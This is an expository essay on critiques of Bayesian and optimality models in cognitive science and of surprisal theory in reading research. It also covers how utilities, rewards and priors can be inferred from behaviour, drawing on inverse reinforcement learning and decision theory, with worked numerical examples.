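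This account uses Bayesian mathematics to explain an error, and it has led to new predictions. People should make the error more often with "feminist" than with "owns a pair of black shoes", even though they consider the shoes more probable, because the description doesn't support the shoes. Experiments confirmed this. The account also implies that people will sometimes rank a conjunction above *both* of its parts, when the evidence supports the conjunction but neither part alone. For example, learning that two tossed coins landed the same way raises the probability of two heads from 1/4 to 1/2, but leaves the probability of heads at 1/2 for each coin. Crupi and Calzavarini report that no competing account predicts this pattern.

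Descriptive models lack the optimal approach's answer to "why", but that need not rule out explanations based on purpose. *Identifying the optimal response is not a necessary step toward explaining function*, a 2009 commentary on Oaksford and Chater, argues that researchers can explain what a process is for without first working out the best possible response. For example, a habit of conservatism might protect people from unreliable informants without being the best protection available. But this explanation would also have to meet Danks's condition, and a value of *c* estimated from people's answers doesn't show where their conservatism came from.

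## The charge that Bayesian models are just-so stories

Critics of Bayesian psychology say that many modelers fit a prior to people's answers and then call those people optimal. Such a fit describes the people whether or not the prior matches the world. The psychologists Bowers and Davis call the resulting accounts just-so stories, after Rudyard Kipling's children's tales, which invent explanations for facts such as the leopard's spots.

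In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Matt Jones and Bradley Love objected to research that tries to explain behavior from rational principles alone, without reference to psychological processes or the brain. They called this approach Bayesian Fundamentalism and compared it to behaviorism, which also set mechanisms aside. In their reply to commentators, *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models* (2011), they contrasted it with a Bayesian Enlightenment that combines rational analysis with mechanisms.

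*Bayesian just-so stories in psychology and neuroscience* (2012), by Bowers and Colin Davis, argues that modelers can change priors, likelihoods and utility functions until almost any behavior looks optimal. It adds that Bayesian theories rarely predict data better than simpler rivals. Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, accused modelers of reporting the tasks on which people do well and choosing the models that happen to fit. (This is Ernest Davis, a different author.)

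### Who believes what

Bowers and Davis sort Bayesian researchers into three groups. Extreme Bayesians study only the computational level and regard questions about mental processes as unanswerable or irrelevant. Methodological Bayesians use the optimal solution as a benchmark for behavior and make no claim about how the mind works. Theoretical Bayesians hold that the mind carries out or approximates Bayesian calculations. On this view, the mind stores priors, estimates likelihoods and multiplies the two for at least some possible hypotheses.

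The distinction matters because the claims need different evidence. A methodological Bayesian has to show that the benchmark narrows the range of possible theories more than existing methods do, while a theoretical Bayesian has to show that Bayesian algorithms explain behavior better than other algorithms. Bowers and Davis complain that researchers move between the two claims. In their 2007 book, for example, Oaksford and Chater challenged the view that reasoning is only a collection of heuristics, but also suspected that the mind relies on methods that need little computation and are merely good enough.

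Leading modelers denied belonging to the groups under attack. Chater and colleagues called Bayesian Fundamentalism "purely a construct" of Jones and Love's imagination. Griffiths and colleagues suspected that theoretical Bayesians, as Bowers and Davis defined them, might not exist either, and said that most modelers hold something close to the methodological view. In *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis replied by quoting examples of the theoretical view, such as Körding and Wolpert's 2006 statement that people's near-optimal behavior makes it likely that the nervous system's algorithm supports Bayesian computation.

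Whether the mind runs such algorithms is a separate question. The charge of flexibility threatens even the methodological view, because modelers can't measure how good behavior is against a benchmark they can adjust to fit it.

### A prior for slow speeds

Objects seem to move more slowly when contrast is low. In 2002 Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson explained this with the model behind the earlier example of speed estimation. Low contrast, like the fog in that example, gives more weight to the prior for slow speeds. They related the illusion to drivers' tendency to speed up in fog.

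The explanation depends on the prior, and Weiss and colleagues wrote that they had "no direct evidence" for it. Bowers and Davis add that the model uses the same prior for everything, although an ideal observer might expect an oncoming car to move faster than a leaf in the wind. Weiss and colleagues also added a function relating a stimulus's actual contrast to its perceived contrast, which they justified only by its closer fit to the data.

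In 2006, Thompson, Brooks and Hammett found that fast motion often looks *faster* at low contrast. A bell-shaped prior centered on zero can't produce this, because it pulls every estimate toward zero, and more strongly as noise increases. Stocker and Simoncelli replied that their version of the model could fit such data with a prior that rises at high speeds, but they gave no independent reason to believe in that prior.

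A little algebra shows how this works. If the noise is Gaussian, the peak of the posterior satisfies

estimate = measurement + noise variance × slope of the log prior at the estimate.

In the original example, the prior falls as speed rises, so the slope is negative and the estimate is lower than the measurement. Where the prior rises, the slope is positive and the estimate is higher than the measurement. Suppose the log prior rises by 0.25 per unit of speed between 20 and 25. A measurement of 20 then gives an estimate of 21 when the noise variance is 4, and 23 when it is 12. A modeler can therefore explain either an underestimate or an overestimate by attributing it to the shape of the prior.

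The revised model still predicts that, in this region, tripling the noise variance should triple the error. Researchers can estimate the noise independently, by testing how well people tell two speeds apart, so the model could be wrong about what people expect. But Weiss and colleagues' "Motion illusions as optimal percepts" also calls the percepts optimal, which requires real objects to move at these speeds as often as the prior implies, and fitting the prior to the illusions gives no evidence that they do.

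### The changing Bayesian reader

Norris's model of word recognition, known as the Bayesian reader, has changed several times. Bowers and Davis list its revisions and extensions.

| Part of the model | Proposal | What it accommodates |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | The prior can include the age at which a reader learned a word, as well as its frequency | Readers recognize words they learned early more easily |
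| Prior | A 50-millisecond glimpse of "table" raises the prior of TABLE | The glimpse speeds up recognition |
| Likelihood | A new way of coding letter positions replaces the first one | "Talbe" also speeds up recognition of TABLE |
| Likelihood | A third coding scheme, not yet implemented in the model in 2012 | Readers can find CAT in TREECAT |

Bowers and Davis object to Norris's 2006 claim that the data had played no part in shaping the model, not to a modeler replacing parts that fail. In their reply to Griffiths and colleagues, they point out that the only constant across the model's versions is the claim that word recognition is near optimal.

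Some of these changes weaken the model more than others. Any theory of reading needs an account of how the eye and brain code letters, so revising that account has little bearing on Bayes' rule. Raising a word's prior after a glimpse makes sense if recently seen words are likely to appear again, as counts of newspaper headlines suggest. Adding the age at which a word was learned is harder to justify. If two words appear equally often in what an adult reads, an ideal reader should expect them equally, whichever one was learned first in childhood. Including age may make the model describe readers better, but the prior is then no longer derived from the environment, which is what made the model attractive.

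### What goalkeepers want

Goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, yet they nearly always dive before they know. Kickers do best aiming high and to one side, but usually shoot low. In 2009 Bar-Eli, Azar and Lurie argued that both behaviors are optimal given what the players want. In their account, goalkeepers feel worse about conceding a goal if they haven't dived, because diving shows effort. Kickers feel worse about missing the net than about having a shot saved, because a miss is entirely their own fault.

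Suppose a goalkeeper saves 30% of penalties by waiting and 15% by diving early. Let each goal have a loss of 1, plus an extra loss *e* for looking idle if the goalkeeper didn't dive early. The expected loss is 0.7 × (1 + *e*) for waiting and 0.85 for diving early. Diving early is optimal if *e* is greater than about 0.21, which requires only a modest fear of looking idle.

Bowers and Davis find this explanation reasonable, but they object that goalkeepers who waited would have been optimal too, under the ordinary aim of preventing goals. The conclusion that goalkeepers are optimal therefore didn't depend on what they did. It would be better supported if someone had first measured *e*, perhaps by asking goalkeepers to rate how bad each kind of goal feels, and had then predicted which of them would wait.

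### Are other models any less flexible?

Griffiths and colleagues answer the charge by distinguishing models from frameworks. Experiments can refute a model, which makes specific assumptions about one phenomenon, but they can't directly refute a framework, which is a set of tools for building models. The Bayesian approach is a framework, as are connectionism, which explains thought with networks of simple units, and the germ theory of disease. Researchers keep a framework if it continues to produce models that make successful new predictions, and drop it if its models constantly need patching.

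Defenders of Bayesian models also say that rival models involve just as many free choices. A connectionist chooses a network's architecture, learning rule, starting state and training examples. Bayesian modelers have to declare their priors, likelihoods and utility functions, which makes their choices easier to see and criticize.

Bowers and Davis reply that they never said Bayesian models had more free choices than others. They emphasized flexibility because Bayesians had claimed that their models had fewer free choices. Norris and James McQueen, for example, had argued that the assumption of optimality removed the need for parameters. Bowers and Davis accept that frameworks should be judged by their productivity, but say that this requires comparing a framework's models with the alternatives.

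That other models are also flexible is a good defense of a Bayesian model as a description. But the charge still stands against claims of optimality, because connectionists who adjust a network to fit people's errors don't conclude that the errors were ideal. Sloman and Fernbach (2008), whom Bowers and Davis cite, made this distinction when they said that a model built in response to the data is descriptive, not rational. Frank (2013), who builds Bayesian models, similarly says that many people find claims of optimality unfalsifiable because modelers rarely specify the problem and the assumptions independently.

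To explain how people solve the four-card puzzle, Oaksford and Chater assumed that the properties mentioned in conditional rules are rare. But when Schroyens and Schaeken analyzed 65 experiments in which people judged whether a conclusion followed from such a rule, they found that the model fit the results only if the properties had high probabilities. Oaksford and Chater replied that people treat a rule as a conjecture when they test it and as an assertion when they reason from it. They also said that some failures might belong to the algorithmic level, which their theory didn't cover. Both replies could be right, but Bowers and Davis ask what result would count against the theory if modelers can assign each failure to a different context or level.

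An assumption introduced to explain an apparent error can still be useful. More people accept a medical treatment when they hear that 80% of patients survive than when they hear that 20% die. Craig McKenzie argued that this is sensible in ordinary life, because a doctor who mentions survival is probably recommending the treatment. Bowers and Davis compare such explanations to those of evolutionary psychology and see nothing distinctively Bayesian in them. But McKenzie's assumption is about doctors as well as patients, so a researcher could test it by recording how doctors describe the treatments they favor.

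### Predicting lifespans and film earnings

The best reply to the charge is to measure the prior before looking at behavior. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) did this in the study of everyday predictions mentioned earlier. Besides lifespans and film earnings, people predicted a poem's length from the position of a friend's favorite line, and a politician's total time in the House of Representatives from the years already served. Different groups saw different numbers, such as a man aged 18, 39, 61, 83 or 96 in the lifespan question. The business publication CFO reported that 350 people took part.

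For the likelihood, the model assumes that the question is equally likely to come up at any point, so if the total is *T*, each smaller amount *t* has a probability density of 1/*T*. The model predicts the median of the posterior. Suppose, for example, that the prior probability of a film earning a total of *T* is proportional to 1/*T*². Multiplying by the likelihood gives a posterior proportional to 1/*T*³ for totals above *t*. The probability that the total exceeds *x* is then (*t*/*x*)², which is one half when *x* = 1.41*t*. The model therefore predicts a total of $14.1 million for a film that has earned $10 million, and $141 million for one that has earned $100 million.

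Marcus and Davis count seven of nine questions for which such models accounted very accurately for people's answers. Griffiths and Tenenbaum tuned the prior for the question about waiting times to people's answers but estimated the other priors from data. They concluded that people's implicit beliefs correspond closely to the statistics of the world. Their results are much better evidence than a prior fitted to illusions, because the records of lifespans did not depend on people's guesses.

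Measured priors can still be disputed. Becker objected in 1991 that human minds produce newspaper headlines, so the counts that Anderson and Schooler used might reflect human forgetting rather than explain it.

Marcus and Davis instead attack the assumption that the question is equally likely to come up at any point in a poem or in a film's earnings. In an online collection of favorite passages from poems, the lines chosen were usually the first or last, and last lines were about twice as common as first lines. Someone who quotes line 12 is therefore quite likely to be quoting the end of a 12-line poem. Films earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* made $158 million of its $533 million in the first three days, so nobody heard $10 million reported as its total so far.

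Changing this assumption can greatly change the prediction. Suppose a film has always earned between 80% and 100% of its total by the time anyone asks, with every share in that range equally likely. With the same prior as before, the best prediction falls from 1.41*t* to about 1.10*t*, or $11 million for a film that has earned $10 million. Marcus and Davis say that taking early earnings into account would give a different prior and show that people overestimated. Strictly, doing so would change the likelihood, because it concerns how the evidence arises.

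Marcus and Davis also say the published graph made the fit look better than it was. It plotted a poem's total length, and anyone given a line number of 67 already knows that the poem has at least 67 lines. When they plotted the number of lines still to come instead, the model had some predictive value but no longer matched people's answers closely.

However, it isn't obvious which likelihood an ideal participant should have used. The numbers came from an experimenter, who might pick any amount, and not from someone following a real film through its run. Griffiths and Tenenbaum answered part of the charge by measuring the priors, but their claim that the predictions were optimal also depends on a likelihood they assumed.

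### Which rivals and which tasks

A close fit is also weaker evidence if nobody has tried another explanation. In 2008 Mozer, Pashler and Homaei reproduced the everyday predictions with a simple rule that used only two remembered examples for each judgment. Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish then ran new experiments in which the Bayesian model did better. Bowers and Davis dismiss this as a contest with a straw man. They suggest that students knew people live to about 75, gave that answer for younger men, and added some years to the ages of older men. This is plausible for lifespans, but it doesn't explain the answers about films. The Bayesian model covers both with one equation and two sets of records, which is an advantage over inventing a rule for each question.

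Comparisons can also count against the Bayesian model. In a 2003 experiment, people tried to touch a green target on a screen while avoiding red penalty regions, and their aim was nearly optimal. But the best place to aim always lay on an obvious line of symmetry. When Wu, Trommershäuser and colleagues moved the best place to aim off that line in 2006, performance fell sharply. People seem to have been using the symmetry as a shortcut that happened to give the optimal answer in the earlier experiment.

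Griffiths and colleagues respond that such comparisons are common, and mention a study of visual search that tested Bayesian models against seven alternatives. They also question whether a Bayesian model should always compete with a model of mental processes. A physicist's theory of flight and a biologist's theory of wing muscles can both be correct. That is a good reason not to reject a computational-level theory just because a model of mental processes fits better. But a researcher who claims that people use priors still needs the comparison, because the claim would be false if people used a shortcut that ignores priors.

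Bowers and Davis propose a non-Bayesian explanation of why people match probabilities, a strategy called win–stay, lose–shift. If a deck contains 70% A cards and 30% B cards, a player who repeats a guess until it is wrong always guesses the letter on the previous card, and so guesses A about 70% of the time. Griffiths and colleagues answer that an algorithm based on the same principle can draw samples from a Bayesian posterior, so the two explanations may differ less than they appear to.

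Marcus and Davis's complaint about the choice of tasks is harder to answer by defending one model at a time. According to the model of falling towers, people understand Newtonian physics but see the blocks' positions imprecisely. Marcus and Davis applied the model to balance beams, which involve the same physics. For a wide range of cases, it predicted that people would always be right. But children and many adults make mistakes, such as counting the weights and ignoring their distance from the pivot. Most people also predict that a rock whirled on a string will follow a curve after its release, although it flies off in a straight line.

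Marcus and Davis list similar pairs of successes and failures in memory, word learning and social judgment. These pairs do not refute the individual models, but they weaken the argument that optimal models should be favored from the start because they are usually right. That argument requires counting the failures as well as the successes.

They found the same freedom in the rule that turns probabilities into choices. In a 2012 study by Michael Frank and Noah Goodman, people decided which object a speaker meant by words such as "blue" or "circle". Suppose a speaker means a blue circle, which is the only circle but one of two blue objects. Frank and Goodman assumed that the speaker chooses each word in proportion to how specific it is, and so says "circle" two-thirds of the time. Under standard decision theory, the speaker would always use the more specific word, and a listener who expected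 this would take "blue" to mean the other blue object. The standard rule fit the data much worse, even though Frank and Goodman had presented their results as showing that speakers follow Bayesian decision theory.

The way they collected the answers may have favored their rule. They told people in the speaker's role to divide $100 between the words, and 67% of the money went on "circle". Marcus and Davis suspect that everyone would have chosen "circle" if simply asked which word they would use.

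Goodman, Frank and several other modelers criticized by Marcus and Davis replied jointly in *Relevant and Robust* (2015). Griffiths and colleagues had already noted that choosing in proportion to probability has a long history in models of choice. That history makes the rule a reasonable part of a description, but it doesn't make the rule optimal unless the modeler also shows that choosing better would take too much time or effort.

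### Whose probabilities predict reading times?

A similar dispute arose in 2026 over surprisal theory, which John Hale introduced in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008. The theory uses a word's probability, given the words before it, to predict how hard the word is to read. A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of this probability, so unlikely words have high surprisal and should take longer to read. Surprisal can also be understood in Bayesian terms, as a measure of how much a reader has to revise the probabilities of different interpretations of the sentence.

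Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, argues that the theory rules nothing out until someone specifies where the probabilities come from. It says that

difficulty = *a* × surprisal + *b*,

where *a* is a positive constant and *b* can depend on the preceding words. For any pattern of difficulty, we can make this true by giving each possible next word a probability proportional to exp(−difficulty). Suppose three words could come next, with difficulties of 1, 2 and 3. Their probabilities are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and their surprisals, using natural logarithms, are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41. Adding 0.59 to each gives back the difficulties. If the difficulties had been 3, 2 and 1, the same recipe would have reversed the probabilities. The proof needs only a mild technical condition, which holds if the difficulty of finishing a sentence never exceeds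 some fixed limit.

Researchers had avoided this problem by taking the probabilities from language models trained on large collections of text. Like the records of film earnings, the text existed independently of the behavior to be explained. If the relevant probabilities are those of the text, models that predict text better should also predict reading times better. At first they did, but in 2023 Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that beyond a certain size, larger models predicted reading times *worse*. Later studies found the same pattern across four families of models and in brain imaging. Cotterell concludes that researchers can no longer use the statistics of text to choose the probabilities. A different collection, such as recorded conversations, might still work, but researchers would need a reason for choosing it.

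Many researchers now compare language models and use those that fit reading times best. In 2026, Yoshida and colleagues went further and trained models on the reading times themselves. These models reproduced readers' slowdown on sentences like "The horse raced past the barn fell", a slowdown that ordinary language models underestimate. But they still failed to reproduce some known patterns, such as the extra difficulty of "the reporter who the senator attacked" compared with "the reporter who attacked the senator". So in practice, training on the data doesn't give the unlimited flexibility of Cotterell's recipe.

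Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, complain instead that calling the theory computational-level has encouraged researchers to treat language models as interchangeable. They compared three models of similar size. Two of them, GPT-2 and Pythia, produced final probabilities with a correlation of 0.92 but built them up differently across their layers. Cotterell replies that this objection would count against any way of measuring a computational-level theory, and such a theory can indeed ignore how a model arrives at the right probabilities. However, Buxó-Lugo and colleagues also found that the models agreed less with people's guesses about unlikely words. These words have high surprisal, so the choice of model could matter most where the theory predicts the greatest difficulty.

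Defenders of surprisal theory could appeal to rational analysis, arguing that readers should expect what their environment makes likely and that any departures might reflect limited memory. Cotterell welcomes this reply, as long as researchers establish the limits without using reading times, since otherwise they would be free to choose the limits that fit. Michael Hahn and colleagues came close to meeting this condition in 2022. They worked out which words a reader with a fixed memory capacity should retain, and three experiments confirmed their predictions. But they took the underlying probabilities from GPT-2, and nobody has shown that these are right for a human reader.

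"Tautological" is too strong a word for a model whose probabilities researchers have already fixed. The theory assumes that all readers share one set of probabilities, and Cotterell accepts that this is testable. A model fitted to some sentences can also fail on others. If it succeeds on them, it may describe what readers expect. To show that these expectations are also optimal, researchers would still have to compare them with the language that readers encounter.

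## When any behaviour counts as optimal

Bowers and Davis complained that modellers can adjust a Bayesian model until almost any behaviour looks optimal. If modellers may choose any utility function, they can make every behaviour look optimal.

### A utility of 1 for whatever the system does

What a system does in each situation is called its policy in reinforcement learning. For any system, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 whenever the system follows its actual policy and 0 whenever it does anything else. That policy then earns 1 at every step, which is the maximum, so no other policy does better. This is true wherever the system's actions lead and however heavily it discounts the future. For example, a faulty cash register that skips every tenth item is optimal if the utility function assigns 1 to skipping those items and ringing up the others, and 0 to anything else.

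The proof works because the utility function is a copy of the behaviour, so it can't predict anything that the modeler didn't copy. Someone who has watched the register handle 100 items can assign a utility of 1 to skipping items 10, 20 and so on up to 100, but those utilities don't predict whether it will skip item 110. Extending the pattern would probably give the right answer, but anyone could do that without mentioning utility.

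### Rewards that fit the same behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out an agent's rewards from its behavior. A basic difficulty, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), is that many different reward functions can make the same policy optimal.

Attaching rewards to states of the world, instead of to actions, blocks the trivial utility function above. But if every state has the same reward, every policy earns the same amount, so every policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a theorem of Ng and Russell's that makes this easy to check. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action *a*,

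(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the rewards of the states, γ is the discount factor, and P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action *a*. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run value of starting in each state and following the policy. The condition therefore requires the policy's next move to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. If every reward is *c*, every state has value *c*/(1 − γ), and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0.

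Ng and Russell suggested choosing rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by a wide margin. This rule for choosing among explanations excludes constant rewards, but it provides no evidence that the chosen explanation is true.

Amin and Singh show which of these ambiguities an experimenter can remove. No experiment can rule out constant rewards. Experiments also can't determine the units, since rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Other ambiguities disappear if the experimenter can change the environment.

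Suppose a mouse can enter any of three rooms, each of which leads back to the start, and always enters room 1. This doesn't reveal how it ranks the other two. If the experimenter closes room 1 and the mouse then prefers room 2 to room 3, we can set the value of room 1 at 1 and room 3 at 0, with room 2 somewhere between. The experimenter can offer a choice between room 2 and a passage that leads to room 1 with probability *q* and otherwise to room 3. If the mouse takes the passage when *q* is 0.8 but not when it is 0.7, room 2 is worth between 0.7 and 0.8. Each choice can halve the remaining range, so ten choices can locate the value to within 0.001. This assumes that the mouse is optimal and knows the probabilities.

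When rewards can depend on moves between states, very different reward functions can produce identical behavior. For example, a delivery robot with a discount factor of 0.9 could receive an added reward of 9 for entering a depot, an added penalty of 1 for each further step it stays, and an added penalty of 10 for leaving. If it leaves at the next step, the visit adds 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 to its total discounted reward. If it stays one step longer, the visit adds 9 − 0.9 × 1 − 0.81 × 10 = 0. The additions never affect which policy is best. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses such changes, which are usually called potential-based reward shaping.

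With a discount factor of 0.5, though, the short visit would add 4, and the robot might start visiting depots for that reason alone. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) uses such differences. If an agent chooses better actions more often than worse ones, according to a rule the researcher knows, the researcher can determine its rewards up to a constant by observing it under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

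The agent's beliefs are also unknown. A person who always carries an umbrella may hate getting wet or may overestimate the chance of rain. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) therefore examines what an agent might do in new conditions under each set of beliefs about the world that fits its past behaviour.

### Wanting to win and wanting to lose

So far the agent has been optimal, with random slips at most. But people also make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the person's skills and biases. An observer who knows the whole policy π has to find a planner and a reward function such that *p*(R) = π.

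Any reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour π, because there is always a planner that ignores the rewards and produces π anyway. A chess player who usually loses may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and be good at it. Reversing both the reward function and the planner's response to it also leaves the behaviour unchanged. A player who wants to win and has certain weaknesses would make the same moves as one who wants to lose and has the same weaknesses, but whose planner treats every goal as its opposite.

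Preferring the simplest explanation does little to rule out trivial ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function. Suppose the shortest program for a person's behavior has 1,000,000 bits, and each basic operation, such as applying a planner to a reward function, adds 100 bits. Any planner and reward function that fit the behavior must then take at least 999,900 bits, because applying the planner to the reward function produces the behavior. The trivial utility function, paired with a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward, needs about 1,000,200 bits, because it adds two operations to the program for the behavior. This pair is therefore within about 300 bits of the simplest possible explanation. Reversing the signs in any explanation changes its length by at most about 100 bits.

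Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanations we would consider sensible are longer than these, because a sensible explanation has to specify how much of each choice is a mistake. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible, but the shortest description of human behavior might refer to goals and mistakes, in which case the sensible explanation would be among the simplest too.

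Their conclusion doesn't depend on the conjecture, since the reversed explanation would still be about as short as the sensible one. A simplicity prior that halves the probability for each extra bit could strongly favor one of the two, but which one could depend on the programming language.

More observation doesn't help either, because the observer already knows the whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what people want requires assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as nearly rational. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about one another's mistakes.

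### Wald's theorem

In statistical decision theory, the researcher fixes the loss function and the likelihood and leaves only the prior open. Suppose the world is in state A or state B, and a test is positive with probability 0.9 in A and 0.2 in B. A person has to say which state it is, and either mistake has a loss of 1.

| Rule | Expected loss in A | Expected loss in B | Priors on A for which it is optimal |
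|---|---|---|---|
| Always say A | 0 | 1 | 0.89 or more |
| Say A if the test is positive | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.18 to 0.89 |
| Always say B | 1 | 0 | 0.18 or less |
| Say A if the test is negative | 0.9 | 0.8 | none |

A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some state. The last rule in the table is inadmissible because following the test is better in both states. The other three are admissible, and each is optimal for some prior.

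The statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s that this is no coincidence. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) explains that if there are finitely many states and the losses are finite, every admissible rule is Bayes, meaning it has the lowest expected loss under some prior.

Even people who refuse to use probabilities can satisfy this definition. Suppose someone wants only to minimize the larger of the two expected losses. Their best policy is to follow the test with probability 10/11 and otherwise say B. This policy has an expected loss of 2/11 in both states, and is also optimal for someone who gives A a prior probability of 2/11. *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* (Kuzmics, 2017) uses Wald's theorem to show more generally that such people choose as if they were maximizing expected utility.

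With infinitely many states, an admissible rule may only be a limit of Bayes rules. The earlier example system estimates speeds with a noise variance of 4. With a prior variance of *V*, it should multiply each measurement by *V*/(*V* + 4), which approaches 1 as *V* grows but never reaches it. Reporting the raw measurement is admissible, but it is not optimal for any ordinary prior. Duanmu and Roy note that every admissible rule is such a limit under certain regularity conditions, although not every such limit is admissible. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) removes the need for limits by allowing priors that give some states infinitely small probabilities.

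Finding that a rule is optimal for *some* prior therefore shows little more than that no other rule does better in every possible state of the world. This standard rules out a person who always answers the opposite of what the test indicates, but not one who always says A, even if A almost never occurs.

### Exchanging priors for losses

If the losses are unknown too, choices may not even determine the prior. In general, a person should say A when

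P(d | A) × P(A) × loss from missing A > P(d | B) × P(B) × loss from missing B.

Suppose one observer gives A a prior probability of 0.8 and considers both mistakes equally bad. This observer says A when 0.8 × P(d | A) > 0.2 × P(d | B). Another gives A a prior probability of 0.5 but considers missing A four times as bad as missing B, and so says A when 0.5 × 4 × P(d | A) > 0.5 × P(d | B). Both conditions reduce to

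P(d | A) / P(d | B) > 1/4.

Both observers say A if the evidence is a third as probable under A as under B, and both say B if it is a fifth as probable. They also agree on every other piece of evidence, so we couldn't tell them apart from any number of choices of this kind.

Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar, in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception* (2014), state that, in general, the best response depends only on the product of the prior, the likelihood and the loss. Multiplying each by a different function of the stimulus leaves the best response unchanged, as long as the three functions multiply to a constant. A third observer could thus respond the same way with even priors and equal losses, by treating all evidence as four times more favorable to A than it is.

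Other tests would distinguish the first two observers. If asked for the probability of A after evidence that favors neither state, the first would say 80% and the second 50%. If a researcher could replace their losses with a $1 fine for any mistake, the first observer's threshold would stay at 1/4, while the second's would rise to 1.

### Two shopping trips

Economists restrict utility functions, usually by assuming that a shopper's utility depends only on the goods bought and that more is better. The first assumption rules out the trivial utility function, which depends on which choice the shopper made on each occasion, and the second rules out a constant utility function.

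Two purchases are then enough to refute the claim that a shopper maximizes utility.

| Trip | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Purchase | Cost | Cost of the other trip's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 1 apple, 2 loaves | $5 | $4 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 2 apples, 1 loaf | $5 | $4 |

On Monday the shopper could have bought Tuesday's goods and had a dollar left for more. Monday's goods must therefore have higher utility than Tuesday's. By the same reasoning, Tuesday's goods must have higher utility than Monday's. No utility function that meets both assumptions can satisfy these conditions.

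The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that contradictions of this kind are the only obstacle to explaining every purchase in a finite set with one utility function in which more is always better. Purchases are inconsistent if some of them can be arranged in a circle so that each time the shopper could have afforded the next purchase in the circle instead, and at least one of those alternatives would have left money over.

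Passing the test means little if the budgets make it impossible to fail. Suppose prices stay the same and the shopper spends her whole budget each week, $5 in the first and $10 in the second. She couldn't have afforded the second week's goods in the first week, so no choices could be inconsistent. The test is informative only when prices change enough that each week's budget can buy something the other week's can't.

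A determined defender can also treat the Monday and Tuesday purchases as optimal by counting bread on Monday and bread on Tuesday as different goods. Grabiszewski (2016), in *On the Rejectability of the Subjective Expected Utility Theory*, makes a similar point about choices under uncertainty. Researchers can't observe which possible states a person has in mind, so they must assume a set of states before testing whether the person maximizes expected utility. If the person fails the test, Grabiszewski recommends checking whether a different set would make the same choices consistent with the theory. This check shows how much the refutation depended on the assumption. But a theorist who always accepts the new states will never find anyone irrational.

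### Measuring the parts separately

Experimenters can also fix the prior and likelihood by telling people what they are. *The Bayesian brain*, a textbook chapter, describes a task like Edwards's experiment with red and blue chips, except that the experimenter picks urn A with probability 0.4 and urn B with probability 0.6, and draws a single marble. Researchers then fit the equation

log odds in the answer = α × log likelihood ratio + β × log prior odds.

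Bayes' rule requires both α and β to be 1. Suppose the marble's color is three times as common in urn A. The correct odds for urn A are 3 × 0.4/0.6 = 2, or a probability of 67%. Someone with α = 0.5 and β = 1 would answer 54%. A meta-analysis found that both numbers are below 1 on average, with β much closer to 1 than α is. This is the conservatism that Edwards found. It counts against the claim that people follow Bayes' rule, unless they misunderstand or don't believe what the experimenter tells them.

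The chapter then explains the low α as the best response to a penalty for changing one's mind. If λ measures the size of this penalty, the best policy is to raise the likelihood to the power 1/(1 + λ). The typical answers in Edwards's experiment, which corresponded to a power of about 0.32, would be optimal with λ at about 2.1. If λ is free to vary, people can count as optimal with any α between 0 and 1. People who consistently overreacted to the evidence would still refute the revised claim, because a penalty can't be negative.

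In other cases, researchers can take the goal as known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a tennis server, who gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Because the rewards are known, researchers can infer much more about the server's beliefs from the server's choices.

It isn't always obvious what to measure. Acerbi and colleagues simulated an experiment in which people see two flashes and then click a mouse to reproduce the interval between them. The priors they recovered from the simulated data were too narrow, because the model could not separate noise in perceiving the interval from noise in clicking. Doubling the number of trials for one range of intervals helped only slightly, but measuring the noise in people's clicks separately removed most of the problem.

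### Why several noise levels help

*Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition*, a 2025 preprint, gave a more optimistic account of what behavior alone can reveal. The work appeared in a journal the next year as *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception* (Hahn, Wang and Wei, 2026). It concerns tasks in which people estimate a quantity on a continuous scale, such as the angle of a line. The model has a prior, a loss equal to the size of the error raised to some power *p*, and an encoding that determines how precisely the person perceives each value.

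If the noise in perception is small and the same on every trial, the answers reveal the encoding. They also reveal the prior if the researcher knows *p*. If *p* is unknown, a model with power *p*₁ gives the same answers as one with power *p*₂ and

new prior ∝ old prior × J^((*p*₂ − *p*₁)/4),

where J measures the precision of the encoding at each value.

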